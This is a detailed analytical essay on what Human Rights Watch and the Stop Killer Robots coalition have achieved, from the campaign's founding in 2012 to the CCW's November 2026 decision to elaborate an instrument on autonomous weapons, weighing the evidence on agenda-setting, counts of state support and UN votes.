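# What the Human Rights Watch Campaign Against Killer Robots Has Achieved

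## How the campaign began and put autonomous weapons on the UN agenda

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on weapons able to choose and attack targets by themselves. Human Rights Watch, a New York-based organisation that investigates abuses around the world, helped found the coalition in 2012 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and coordinated it until 2021. Governments now discuss these weapons every year at the United Nations but have not agreed on a treaty.

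An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human input. A soldier may switch it on and limit where and for how long it operates, but nobody approves the particular strike. An ordinary armed drone falls outside the definition, because a distant pilot picks the target and fires. The boundary is less neat than this suggests. Autonomy is a way of working rather than a type of hardware, so the same machine may run with an operator one day and without one the next, and some defences against incoming missiles have fired automatically for decades. Human Rights Watch had more advanced machines in mind. At the campaign's launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) described fully autonomous weapons as "potential future weapons" and asked for a pre-emptive ban, meaning a prohibition before any army used them. (The campaign later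 changed this demand.)

Human Rights Watch came to the subject through its Arms Division, whose staff practised what they call humanitarian disarmament, which means campaigning against weapons because of what they do to people rather than how they affect the balance of power between states. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, the organisation had already contributed to the treaties against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Steve Goose directed the division in 2012, and Mary Wareham, its advocacy director, became the new campaign's coordinator. Human Rights Watch has since merged the division into a larger one covering crisis, conflict and arms, where Wareham manages the arms programme, according to its staff profile *Mary Wareham*.

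Two UN forums are relevant to the campaign. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, is a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members meet in Geneva and by custom decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The General Assembly in New York decides by majority vote, with one vote for each UN member and no veto. An Assembly resolution can ask the Secretary-General for a report, set up a meeting, put a subject on the following year's agenda or convene treaty negotiations, as the Assembly did for nuclear weapons in 2016. But only a treaty can oblige a state to give up a weapon, and it binds only the states that join.

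A campaign can have four kinds of influence, and it may succeed at one and fail at another. It can lead governments to put a subject on their agenda, to support what the campaigners ask for, and to turn that support into binding law. It can also lead armies and companies to change their conduct, with or without a law. Each kind raises the problem of attribution, the question of whether the result would have come about anyway. Because we can't observe what would have happened from 2012 onward without Human Rights Watch, the evidence is limited to the order of events, comparison with similar campaigns, and the testimony of people who mostly have a stake in the answer.

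Agenda is the easiest of the four to check. Here, a weapon counts as being on the agenda once a standing body of states has agreed to give it meeting time under a formal mandate. Autonomous weapons met that standard on 15 November 2013, after being far from it two years earlier.

### From a roboticist's warning to a Geneva mandate

*Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) traces the idea to Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no background in advocacy. In 2007 Sharkey began asking states to negotiate a global code of conduct on autonomous weapons. Two years later he and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and looked for a powerful organisation to take up the cause. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which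 acts as guardian of the laws of war, both declined. The subject seemed "too science-fiction". Richard Moyes, a British campaigner against cluster munitions, had said in March 2008 that he would like to work for a ban, but he found little support in his own organisation. As late as spring 2011, no established disarmament group had formally put the subject on its programme.

Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, discussed autonomous weapons in a speech at San Remo in September 2011. In October, Human Rights Watch included the subject in an internal planning memo. Wareham later told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that staff passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency". On 5 March 2012 Article 36, a small British organisation that Moyes had founded the year before with Thomas Nash, became the first NGO to publicly call for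 a ban. Human Rights Watch started work on a report soon afterwards.

The sources disagree about when the coalition was founded. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the founding meeting in New York to 17 November 2012. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, a notice from one of the founders, gives 19 October, and Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* also gives October. The October date is very probably right, because it comes from participants writing within about a year of the event. They list seven organisations (ICRAC, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences), all of which were on the steering committee at the launch. The November list includes three names that were not, so it may describe a later meeting.

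The one-month difference bears on who was leading whom. If the founders met in October, they had agreed to campaign together before Human Rights Watch published anything on autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots* on 19 November 2012. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war, because rules such as the duty to spare civilians require human judgement, and that states should therefore prohibit them. According to Stop Killer Robots, it was the first detailed NGO report on the various objections to such weapons. Two days later, the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons.

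The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. Within seven months three UN bodies had taken up the subject, and most of what we know about the sequence comes from Stop Killer Robots. A week after the launch, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, issued a report in which he listed objections to "lethal autonomous robots" and asked every state to adopt a moratorium. He presented it to the Human Rights Council on 30 May. Twenty states spoke, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and only the United Kingdom openly opposed a ban. In October, another fifteen states gave their views for the first time at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Human Rights Watch gave delegates there a paper of questions and answers, and ICRAC brought a call for a ban signed by 272 scientists in 37 countries (Stop Killer Robots 2013).

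On 15 November the CCW's members, then 117, agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2014. Any member could have blocked the decision, but none objected. The agreement came four days before the first anniversary of the publication of *Losing Humanity*.

The subject has stayed on the agenda since. CCW members held informal meetings for three years and have met as a formal expert group since 2017. In 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, asking the Secretary-General for a report. In 2024 it adopted a second, setting up talks in New York. Ninety-six states attended those talks in May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, also notes that the discussion spread from Geneva to New York that year.

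### Who or what made the difference

In its account of 2013, Stop Killer Robots said that it "can claim much of the credit" for drawing attention to these weapons. The timing gives that claim some support. Sharkey and his colleagues had been warning about the weapons for five years and, according to the campaign, no government had voiced any concern. After the established disarmament groups joined in, governments meeting in Geneva acted within about a year.

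There are at least two reasons to be cautious about crediting the campaign. First, Heyns can hardly have written his report in the week after the launch, so he must have begun earlier, and it is hard to tell how far *Losing Humanity* prompted him. It was also his report, not the campaign's, that gave states their occasion to speak in May. Second, the CCW decision committed states to nothing beyond four days of discussion, and the campaign's own account gives the diplomats a motive that had little to do with robots. They did not want the CCW to become as idle as the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, which had done no substantive work since 1997. That made the CCW receptive to a new issue, but someone still had to raise this one, and there were other new weapons it could have discussed instead.

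The political scientist Charli Carpenter gives Human Rights Watch a central role in explaining why autonomous weapons became a campaign issue when they did. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen report, she argues that a few well-connected organisations, mainly Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross committee, act as gatekeepers for humanitarian disarmament. Smaller groups, donors and officials consider an issue worth their time once a gatekeeper adopts it, while an issue that a gatekeeper declines languishes, however deserving it may be. Autonomous weapons seem to fit this argument well. Carpenter found that they had no salience among disarmament organisations in 2009, and both gatekeepers had turned the scientists away. Then Kellenberger gave his speech, Human Rights Watch published its report, and people "started to get it".

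Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think this gets the direction of influence wrong. They argue that powerful organisations often wait until others have taken up a cause, then join because latecomers have less say over how a campaign defines the problem and what it demands. They call this competition for "issue-control". They also shift attention from organisations to career campaigners, who take their contacts and methods with them when they move between NGOs. When a campaign winds down, these people look for a new target, preferably one that suits their skills.

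To test this, they compared six disarmament campaigns, on landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in towns and killer robots. They took the official list of partners from each campaign's website, mapped which organisations' sites linked to which others, and used network software to calculate how central each organisation was. They then asked people at the most central ones whom they regarded as important, now and in the past. They combined this with campaign documents and the careers that campaigners had listed on LinkedIn and Facebook.

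They found that seven of the eight organisations they list on the killer robots steering committee at its launch had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who were. Wareham had helped to coordinate the landmine campaign before working on cluster munitions and small arms. Nash had coordinated the cluster munitions coalition, and Laura Boillot had directed it. Boillot also chaired the opening session of the killer robots campaign's founding conference in London (Stop Killer Robots, 2013). This part of the argument is convincing. The campaign moved quickly in 2013 because old colleagues were running it, as well as because of one organisation's reputation.

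Their reading of Kellenberger's speech is also hard to dispute. He said that nobody had yet weaponised such systems and asked his audience to consider whether the systems might cause fewer civilian casualties than existing weapons, which is a strange way for a gatekeeper to put an issue on the agenda.

The researchers have weaker evidence for why Human Rights Watch moved in 2012. Links between websites can show which groups are central to a network but not why they joined, and they can mislead even about centrality. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had the highest centrality score in the killer robots campaign, yet when the researchers searched its disarmament website in 2017, they found "killer robots" 28 times and "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times. They infer the motive from the order of events: a memo without urgency, then Article 36's call, then action. Wareham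 told them about the memo and described how the founders agreed on a goal and a leadership body, but in the passages they quote, she does not say that Human Rights Watch acted for fear that Article 36 would act first.

The theory can also be made to fit conflicting evidence. It predicts that new campaigns start when people and money become available, and the cluster munitions treaty had entered into force in August 2010. But by 2012, campaigns on nuclear and explosive weapons were already competing for the same people and money. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen attribute the early start to rivalry, which led the organisations to "jump the gun". If launches in both quiet and crowded periods count in favour of the theory, the timing of this one is weak evidence for it.

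Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen apply the same reasoning to the choice of a ban over regulation. Regulating autonomous weapons would have meant long technical arguments about sensors, programming and degrees of autonomy, where ICRAC's scientists were the experts. The landmine veterans knew how to win support for a ban on humanitarian grounds. Wareham told them, "Arms control is about controlling weapons. What we do is humanitarian disarmament." It seems right that the veterans preferred the approach they knew, but more doubtful that they overrode the scientists. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe ICRAC as favouring tighter regulation and being invited only after the others had agreed to campaign. The campaign's account, however, includes ICRAC in the discussions in October 2012, and a year later ICRAC was collecting signatures for a ban. Its members may have changed their minds once they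 had allies, but the professionals do not seem to have pushed them aside.

The two explanations conflict less than their authors suggest, because they mostly answer different questions. Carpenter explains why the cause spread after Human Rights Watch adopted it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen explain why Human Rights Watch adopted it at that time and in that form. They disagree about what would have happened if Human Rights Watch had refused a second time. In Carpenter's view, only a handful of academics would have kept working on the subject. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's view, Article 36 and its allies from earlier campaigns would have gone ahead, and Human Rights Watch would have had to follow or lose its say. The evidence doesn't settle this, because Article 36 had been campaigning for only about seven months when the coalition formed, too short a time to show what it could have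 done without its larger partner.

Two German political scientists who examined the campaign's strategy in 2020 wrote that governments almost unanimously credit civil society, as represented by the campaign, with putting autonomous weapons on the agenda of UN arms control talks. They cite no survey or tally for this, and one of them belongs to ICRAC, a member of the campaign, so their judgment is not independent. But their main finding was critical of the campaign, which they said had copied its strategy from earlier successes even though that strategy suited autonomous weapons badly. Together with the speed of events in 2013, their statement makes it likely that organised campaigning brought the subject to the UN years earlier than would otherwise have happened. It does not show how to divide the credit among the campaigners.

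### What belongs to Human Rights Watch

The idea came from outside Human Rights Watch. Sharkey and ICRAC were making the case before the organisation would listen, and Article 36 was the first NGO to call publicly for a ban. Article 36 also introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which has shaped much of the later debate. Under this proposed standard, a person must understand and direct a weapon's use of force closely enough to be held responsible for it.

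Human Rights Watch produced *Losing Humanity*, the report that turned a worry among specialists into a documented demand. Goose edited it, and Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, commented on it at length and, by Wareham's account, coined the term "killer robots". Human Rights Watch then ran the coalition's daily work for most of a decade, with Wareham as coordinator. During those years the subject went from nothing to a permanent place on the agenda in Geneva. "We've gone from zero to hero," Wareham said at her farewell (Stop Killer Robots, 2021), which seems a fair description of getting onto the agenda. It seems reasonable to credit the scientists with the warning, Article 36 with the first move, and Human Rights Watch with the largest single share of the work that made governments respond.

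Human Rights Watch had a smaller part in what came later. Wareham stepped down in March 2021 and handed over to what she called, in Stop Killer Robots' *Passing the Baton*, the campaign's "talented staff team". Article 36 guided that team at first, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022), and Moyes served as coordinator until January 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Nicole van Rooijen, formerly of the Red Cross committee, has led the work from Geneva as executive director since January 2025. Human Rights Watch now has one of the twelve seats on the steering committee and still publishes on the subject, most recently in a report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic for the New York talks of May 2025.

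The coalition has grown from 7 organisations to 48 by the end of its first year, 174 in its annual report for 2020 and 301, in 76 countries, at the end of 2025. Membership is a better measure of the campaign's breadth than of its members' effort. For example, when Boillot was asked in 2017 about the priorities of Article 36, a founding member that still sits on the steering committee, the answer was explosive weapons and a nuclear ban. The campaign gives its members small grants for national and regional work, which totalled $232,280 in the year to March 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024*.

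The campaign's budget is modest for an organisation that lobbies most of the world's governments. Mines Action Canada managed its money for years, until the campaign became financially independent in August 2025, so its first separate accounts cover just five months. In that time it took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent about 481,000, according to Stop Killer Robots. Most of the money in 2025 came through one intermediary, the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva.

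## How many governments support the campaign, and what the counts measure

Support here means that a government has publicly asked for new binding law on autonomous weapons. Agreeing to discuss the weapons isn't enough, because a government can do that without having a view on them. In the autumn of 2026, the campaign and its monitoring team put the number of supportive states at 130, then 163, then 98, all within three months. The figures are compatible because each measures a different act, though none measures what the campaign counted in its early years.

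### The first list

The campaign began by counting governments that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. According to the press report *What happened at the UN killer robot debate*, 87 countries attended the CCW's first meeting of experts in May 2014, and five supported a pre-emptive ban. The count reached 28 in November 2018 and 30 in 2020. The last figure comes from Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), which surveyed what 97 countries had said about these weapons at the UN and in other multilateral forums.

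Human Rights Watch could count a country as a supporter on the basis of one sentence in international talks. Bolivia qualified with a statement in April 2015, its only comment on the subject up to 2020. Belgium's parliament endorsed a ban on the use of killer robots in 2018, and in December 2019 Canada's prime minister told the foreign minister to advance international efforts towards a ban. Human Rights Watch left both countries out, apparently because neither government had backed a new treaty in international talks. It included Colombia, which had called for a treaty to retain meaningful human control but had not explicitly called for a ban.

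Human Rights Watch's list of 30 supporters includes China, which backs only part of the ban the campaign wants. In April 2018 China called for a ban, then explained that it meant only a ban on use. A state could comply with such a ban while developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* (2017) had described the campaign's goal as a protocol against development, production and use, so China accepted one of the three parts. Human Rights Watch reported this limitation and called it "unsurprising" in a country so advanced in pursuing these weapons, but kept China on the list. If China is excluded for this reason, the list falls to 29 and loses its only permanent member of the Security Council.

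### A new demand and a new list

In 2017 the campaign wanted CCW members to conclude a protocol banning killer robots by the end of 2019. In 2019 it asked for a treaty that would ban these weapons and also "preserve meaningful human control" over the use of force (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019). This widened the demand, since preserving control also requires rules for the weapons that stay legal. By December 2021, ahead of that month's CCW review conference, the campaign was proposing a ban on some autonomous weapons and regulation of the rest (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) still calls for this combination, with the ban covering every autonomous weapon that targets people.

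The idea of meaningful human control probably did much to cause the change. By 2020 Human Rights Watch was defining the weapons it wanted to ban as those that lack such control. Anyone who accepts that definition soon has to say how much control other weapons need, and any answer amounts to a regulation. A government that owns automatic missile defences and fears that a plain ban would cover them can also accept a two-part demand more easily. The timing may matter too, because the change came around when Wareham handed over to a team guided by Article 36, the organisation that had introduced the phrase.

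With its new formula, the campaign moved towards a position that many governments already held. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries with about 125 members according to Human Rights Watch, had been calling since 2018 for an instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations".

The rise from 30 states in 2020 to 130 in 2026 therefore does not mean that support has quadrupled. Automated Decision Research, which Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* describes as the campaign's monitoring team, compiles the newer list. It counts states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since its monitoring began, so a government that wants to restrict these weapons without banning any of them can qualify. Human Rights Watch mentioned the Non-Aligned Movement's statements in 2020 but did not add the movement's members to its 30. If it had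 been counting support for a binding instrument, and had credited each member with the group's statements, its total would have passed 100 that year.

A fairer starting point is December 2021, when UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, counted 66 countries that had explicitly called for a binding instrument and noted that New Zealand had just joined them. By April 2025, Automated Decision Research counted 129 states in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions. The two organisations may have used slightly different rules, but support seems to have nearly doubled in a little over three years. It then almost stopped growing, reaching only 130 states by September 2026.

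Governments also differ widely in ways the total does not show. SIPRI (2025) treats their positions as more varied than for or against a treaty. France, for example, said in 2023 that it was ready to negotiate measures without defining what kind of instrument would contain them. States also put different amounts of effort into the talks. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's March 2026 session. Thirteen of them, or half, supported a binding instrument, compared with two thirds of all states. Eight did not, and five had declared no position.

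### What the General Assembly voted for

UN votes are easier to verify than statements. The General Assembly's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, votes on a draft resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes on it some weeks later.

| Year | What the Assembly asked for | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
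| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Open consultations in New York, lasting two days | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion of the CCW expert group's text, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Unconfirmed | 163 in favour; other votes unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Small changes in these totals often come from absences. Votes in favour fell by 12 between the two votes of 2023, but 26 states did not take part in the second, which the Assembly held on 22 December. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) shows that Antigua and Barbuda, a co-sponsor of the resolution, was one of them.

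None of the first three resolutions opened treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2024) recorded 58 submissions from more than 73 countries for the Secretary-General's report. The 2024 resolution went a little further by setting up talks that states outside the CCW could join, but its sponsors wrote it so that the talks would support the Geneva expert group rather than compete with it. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots blamed "a small number of highly-militarised states" for cutting back the text.

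The May 2025 consultations let governments discuss ethics and human rights, which were not the main focus in Geneva. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among those that asked who would be legally responsible for an unlawful attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) explained that a court can hardly convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator cannot understand, and that civil claims against programmers and developers face other obstacles.

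In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly encouraged "further exchanges", with no date or place, rather than ordering a second round, and sent the matter back to the CCW. Its language about a treaty had also softened. In 2024 the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations, but a year later it noted calls to "commence" them, although the Secretary-General had set 2026 as the date for finishing a treaty.

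So voting in favour has required very little of governments. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists 164 votes for the resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 December 2025, 167 for a broader one on military AI and 177 for one against an arms race in space. Majorities of this size are common for disarmament resolutions that require little of governments. The same day, the resolution on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which many states reject, got 119 votes in favour and 45 against. If the Assembly voted on opening talks for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, the vote might be closer to that split.

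The opposition is small but has become more powerful. Arab News Japan's *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) reports that Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted no in the Assembly in 2023, while the United States voted in favour. In 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted no, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* lists Israel and India among the 15 states that abstained. In 2025, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined those three in voting no.

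The American change matters most, because the United States is one of the countries investing most heavily in such weapons. But it may not reflect a new view of these weapons, since on the same day the United States also voted against the resolutions on military AI, on AI in nuclear command systems, on an arms race in space and on a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine moved the other way, abstaining in 2024 but not in 2025.

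These roll calls can also be used to check the campaign's first list. Argentina, China and Nicaragua were among the 30 countries said to want a ban in 2020, but all three abstained in 2025 on a resolution far weaker than a ban. Governments and their alliances change, so a statement made in 2016 or 2018 is weak evidence of what a country would sign now. The same is true of any running total of past statements, including the 130.

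### One year, three totals

The 163 governments counted in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* are those that voted yes in the First Committee in October 2026. A government could be counted without having said anything about a treaty.

Each of the 130 governments had said at some point since the monitoring began that it favoured a legally binding instrument. To be counted, a government did not have to repeat this in 2026 or belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any such instrument was most likely to be negotiated.

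The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the campaign published halfway through the CCW's review conference in November. It seems to count states that backed a binding instrument at the conference, either alone or, presumably, through a joint statement. Backing one there was a greater commitment for a government, because the members were about to decide what to do next. If all 98 belonged to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its members. The conference agreed to draft an instrument but, despite their support, left open whether it would be binding.

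Fewer governments support stronger commitments, and press reports can blur the difference between commitments. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on "a legally binding ban". But the campaign's headline mentioned an instrument, which could contain regulations as well as prohibitions.

Another count had risen in a similar way two months earlier. Automated Decision Research had been counting states willing to start negotiations on the basis of the expert group's draft text. It found 46 at the end of 2025, another 26 in March 2026 and four more at the final session in September, for a total of 76. Some joined through a statement by the African Group, so they did not need to make their own. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members.

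The monitors added that some of the 76 states had not yet explicitly supported a legal instrument. Three days later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described a record number of states as "supporting negotiations on legally binding rules". Human Rights Watch probably meant these 76 states, in which case it claimed more than the monitors had found.

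### Did the campaign win this support?

Twenty-six of the 28 countries on the November 2018 list belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement or attended it as observers, as Brazil, China and Mexico do. Half of the 30 countries on the 2020 list were in Latin America. Austria was the only European Union member, and there were no NATO members. This looks much like the usual division in disarmament diplomacy, in which militarily weaker countries favour treaties that would restrain stronger ones. Many of the listed countries might have supported a ban whoever proposed it.

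The movement's position only partly explains why governments called for a ban. Fewer than a quarter of its members had done so individually by 2018, and India, a member, voted against the 2023 resolution. The campaign could plausibly have prompted some governments to make national statements, since it briefed diplomats in Geneva and gave governments that spoke public credit by listing them. Many of the calls that Human Rights Watch recorded date from April 2016 and April 2018, when CCW members were meeting on the subject. That timing is consistent with the campaign's influence, but also with the simpler explanation that the meetings gave governments an occasion to make statements.

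Austria did more than the campaign to bring about the Assembly's resolutions. Only a government can introduce one, and Austria led the sponsors in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It had called for a ban in April 2018, and four months later it, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations. When it introduced the 2025 draft, Austria said a legal framework "with clear red lines" remained a priority. The campaign wanted the Assembly to act and welcomed the first resolution. But it called the 2024 and 2025 texts "extremely disappointing" for failing to reflect the demand for negotiations, so it evidently did not control what Austria, its most useful ally, was willing to propose.

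NATO members have mostly stopped sponsoring the resolutions, a change that the vote totals do not show. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) lists 43 sponsors, including Austria and 15 NATO members, among them Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The campaign's 2024 list has 27 sponsors, three of them in NATO. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists 31, and Belgium is the only NATO member left. A government can stop sponsoring a text and still vote for it, so this does not amount to opposition. But the sponsors again resemble the list of 2018, after a year in which the campaign's cause had attracted a good part of Europe.

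Regional meetings probably account for some of the growth after 2021. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Belén, Costa Rica, and issued a joint communiqué calling for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. That September, the Caribbean Community adopted a declaration committing its members to work towards one. Fifteen Latin American countries had already called for a ban by 2020, so most of the new supporters must have come from the Caribbean and the smaller states of Central America. Governments hosted these meetings and signed the declarations, and we cannot tell from the order of events alone how much campaigners influenced them.

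Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition while the list of governments calling for a ban grew from 5 to 30, and it compiled the fullest version of that list. The number of states in favour of a binding instrument rose from 67 to 130 after it had given up that role. By then the demand was broader and easier to support than the one Human Rights Watch had launched in 2013.

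## Why the Geneva talks have produced no treaty

The third kind of influence, on law, is the easiest to judge because it depends on whether states have adopted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Thirteen years after the CCW took up the subject, they have not. CCW members have instead agreed on a series of mandates, each weaker than what the campaign wanted at the time.

### From discussing to drafting

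Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the 2013 mandate was only "to discuss the questions" these weapons raised. Three years of informal meetings followed before the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up the expert group in December 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). Members hold these conferences about every five years to review the treaty. Although it is called an expert group, any member can take part, and the delegates speak for their governments.

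In November 2019, weeks before the deadline the campaign had set for a protocol, members adopted eleven guiding principles instead. These confirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but they contain no prohibitions and are not legally binding. Members also disagreed about terminology that year. France rejected the term "human control" in the expert group's report, although its own armed forces minister had used it approvingly a few months earlier. Russia insisted that autonomy was not a central characteristic of autonomous weapons. Both accounts come from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which belongs to the campaign.

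The expert group was supposed to give the Sixth Review Conference a report in December 2021 but could not agree on one, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The conference told the group to continue and to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with the CCW's existing protocols as one example (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 members went further and asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They left the instrument's legal nature open, so it could be a treaty or a political declaration.

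The meetings got worse even as the mandates improved. According to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024), Russia would confirm the rules of procedure in November 2024 only if members restricted what observers could do, so the annual meeting was held informally. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Reaching Critical Will reports that its president, a Ugandan diplomat, had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and that delegates skipped the general debate.

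### What states agreed in September 2026

The expert group nevertheless finished its task on 4 September 2026, when it adopted a set of elements by consensus, so Russia, the United States and Israel did not block the text. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

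In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls this formula a mixed success. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, so a piece of equipment counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. The final version requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it, and these roles may change from one attack to the next. Sari points out that equipment might then count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data into an attack, and that people could not always tell in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon.

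*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 that draws on the conference documents, gives the most detailed account of the rest. The elements call on states to keep these weapons under responsible human command, to limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and to make sure, where feasible, that someone can switch the weapon off. They also cover biased data and operators' tendency to trust machines too readily.

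Human Rights Watch welcomed the description of the weapons and the statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. The International Committee of the Red Cross was more critical, saying that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions and had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. A ban on weapons whose behaviour cannot be predicted had wide support but was left out of the final text. The text also omits a ban on weapons that target people, which is central to the campaign's demand.

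The campaign's language about human control, which France would not accept in 2019, is now in an agreed text, and Article 36 and Human Rights Watch can fairly claim some credit for that. But some governments also limited what they had accepted. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey said that the references to control and judgment "do not establish new legal standards", and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

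### The November 2026 conference

Supporters of a treaty had placed their hopes in the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026, presented the conference as the chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol. On 29 October, the First Committee had called on CCW members to move to negotiations, with only the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voting against.

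Governments arrived with incompatible plans. The United States asked for a five-year mandate and argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best, because states could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol drafted within about a year, and said states should negotiate their remaining disagreements rather than discuss them all again. Another draft mandate in the conference papers provided for a protocol but allowed an extra year. The table follows the comparison by 日本時事新聞.

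| Proposal or decision | What the expert group would produce | Due date | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Other draft mandate | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of unspecified legal nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

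Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). It also objected to the rules of procedure, and the conference had to cancel some formal meetings, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), citing Politico, says Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get around the obstruction. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

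Besides Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, two EU diplomats told Politico. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred the vaguer "international instrument" to a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their position in the last hours of the talks because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

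Delegates reached the compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They settled on the word "elaborate" after some countries objected to "negotiate", the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The final document instructs the expert group to draw up an instrument by consensus, but does not prejudge its nature. The group must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

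The group's new mandate is to elaborate a whole instrument, rather than the "possible measures" of the 2021 mandate. That is progress, and the two-year term is much closer to what the seven states wanted than to the American plan. But members postponed a decision on the question that mattered most to the campaign. The group will work by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028 as easily as either could have blocked one in November. Unless at least one opponent changes its mind, a binding protocol in 2028 looks unlikely.

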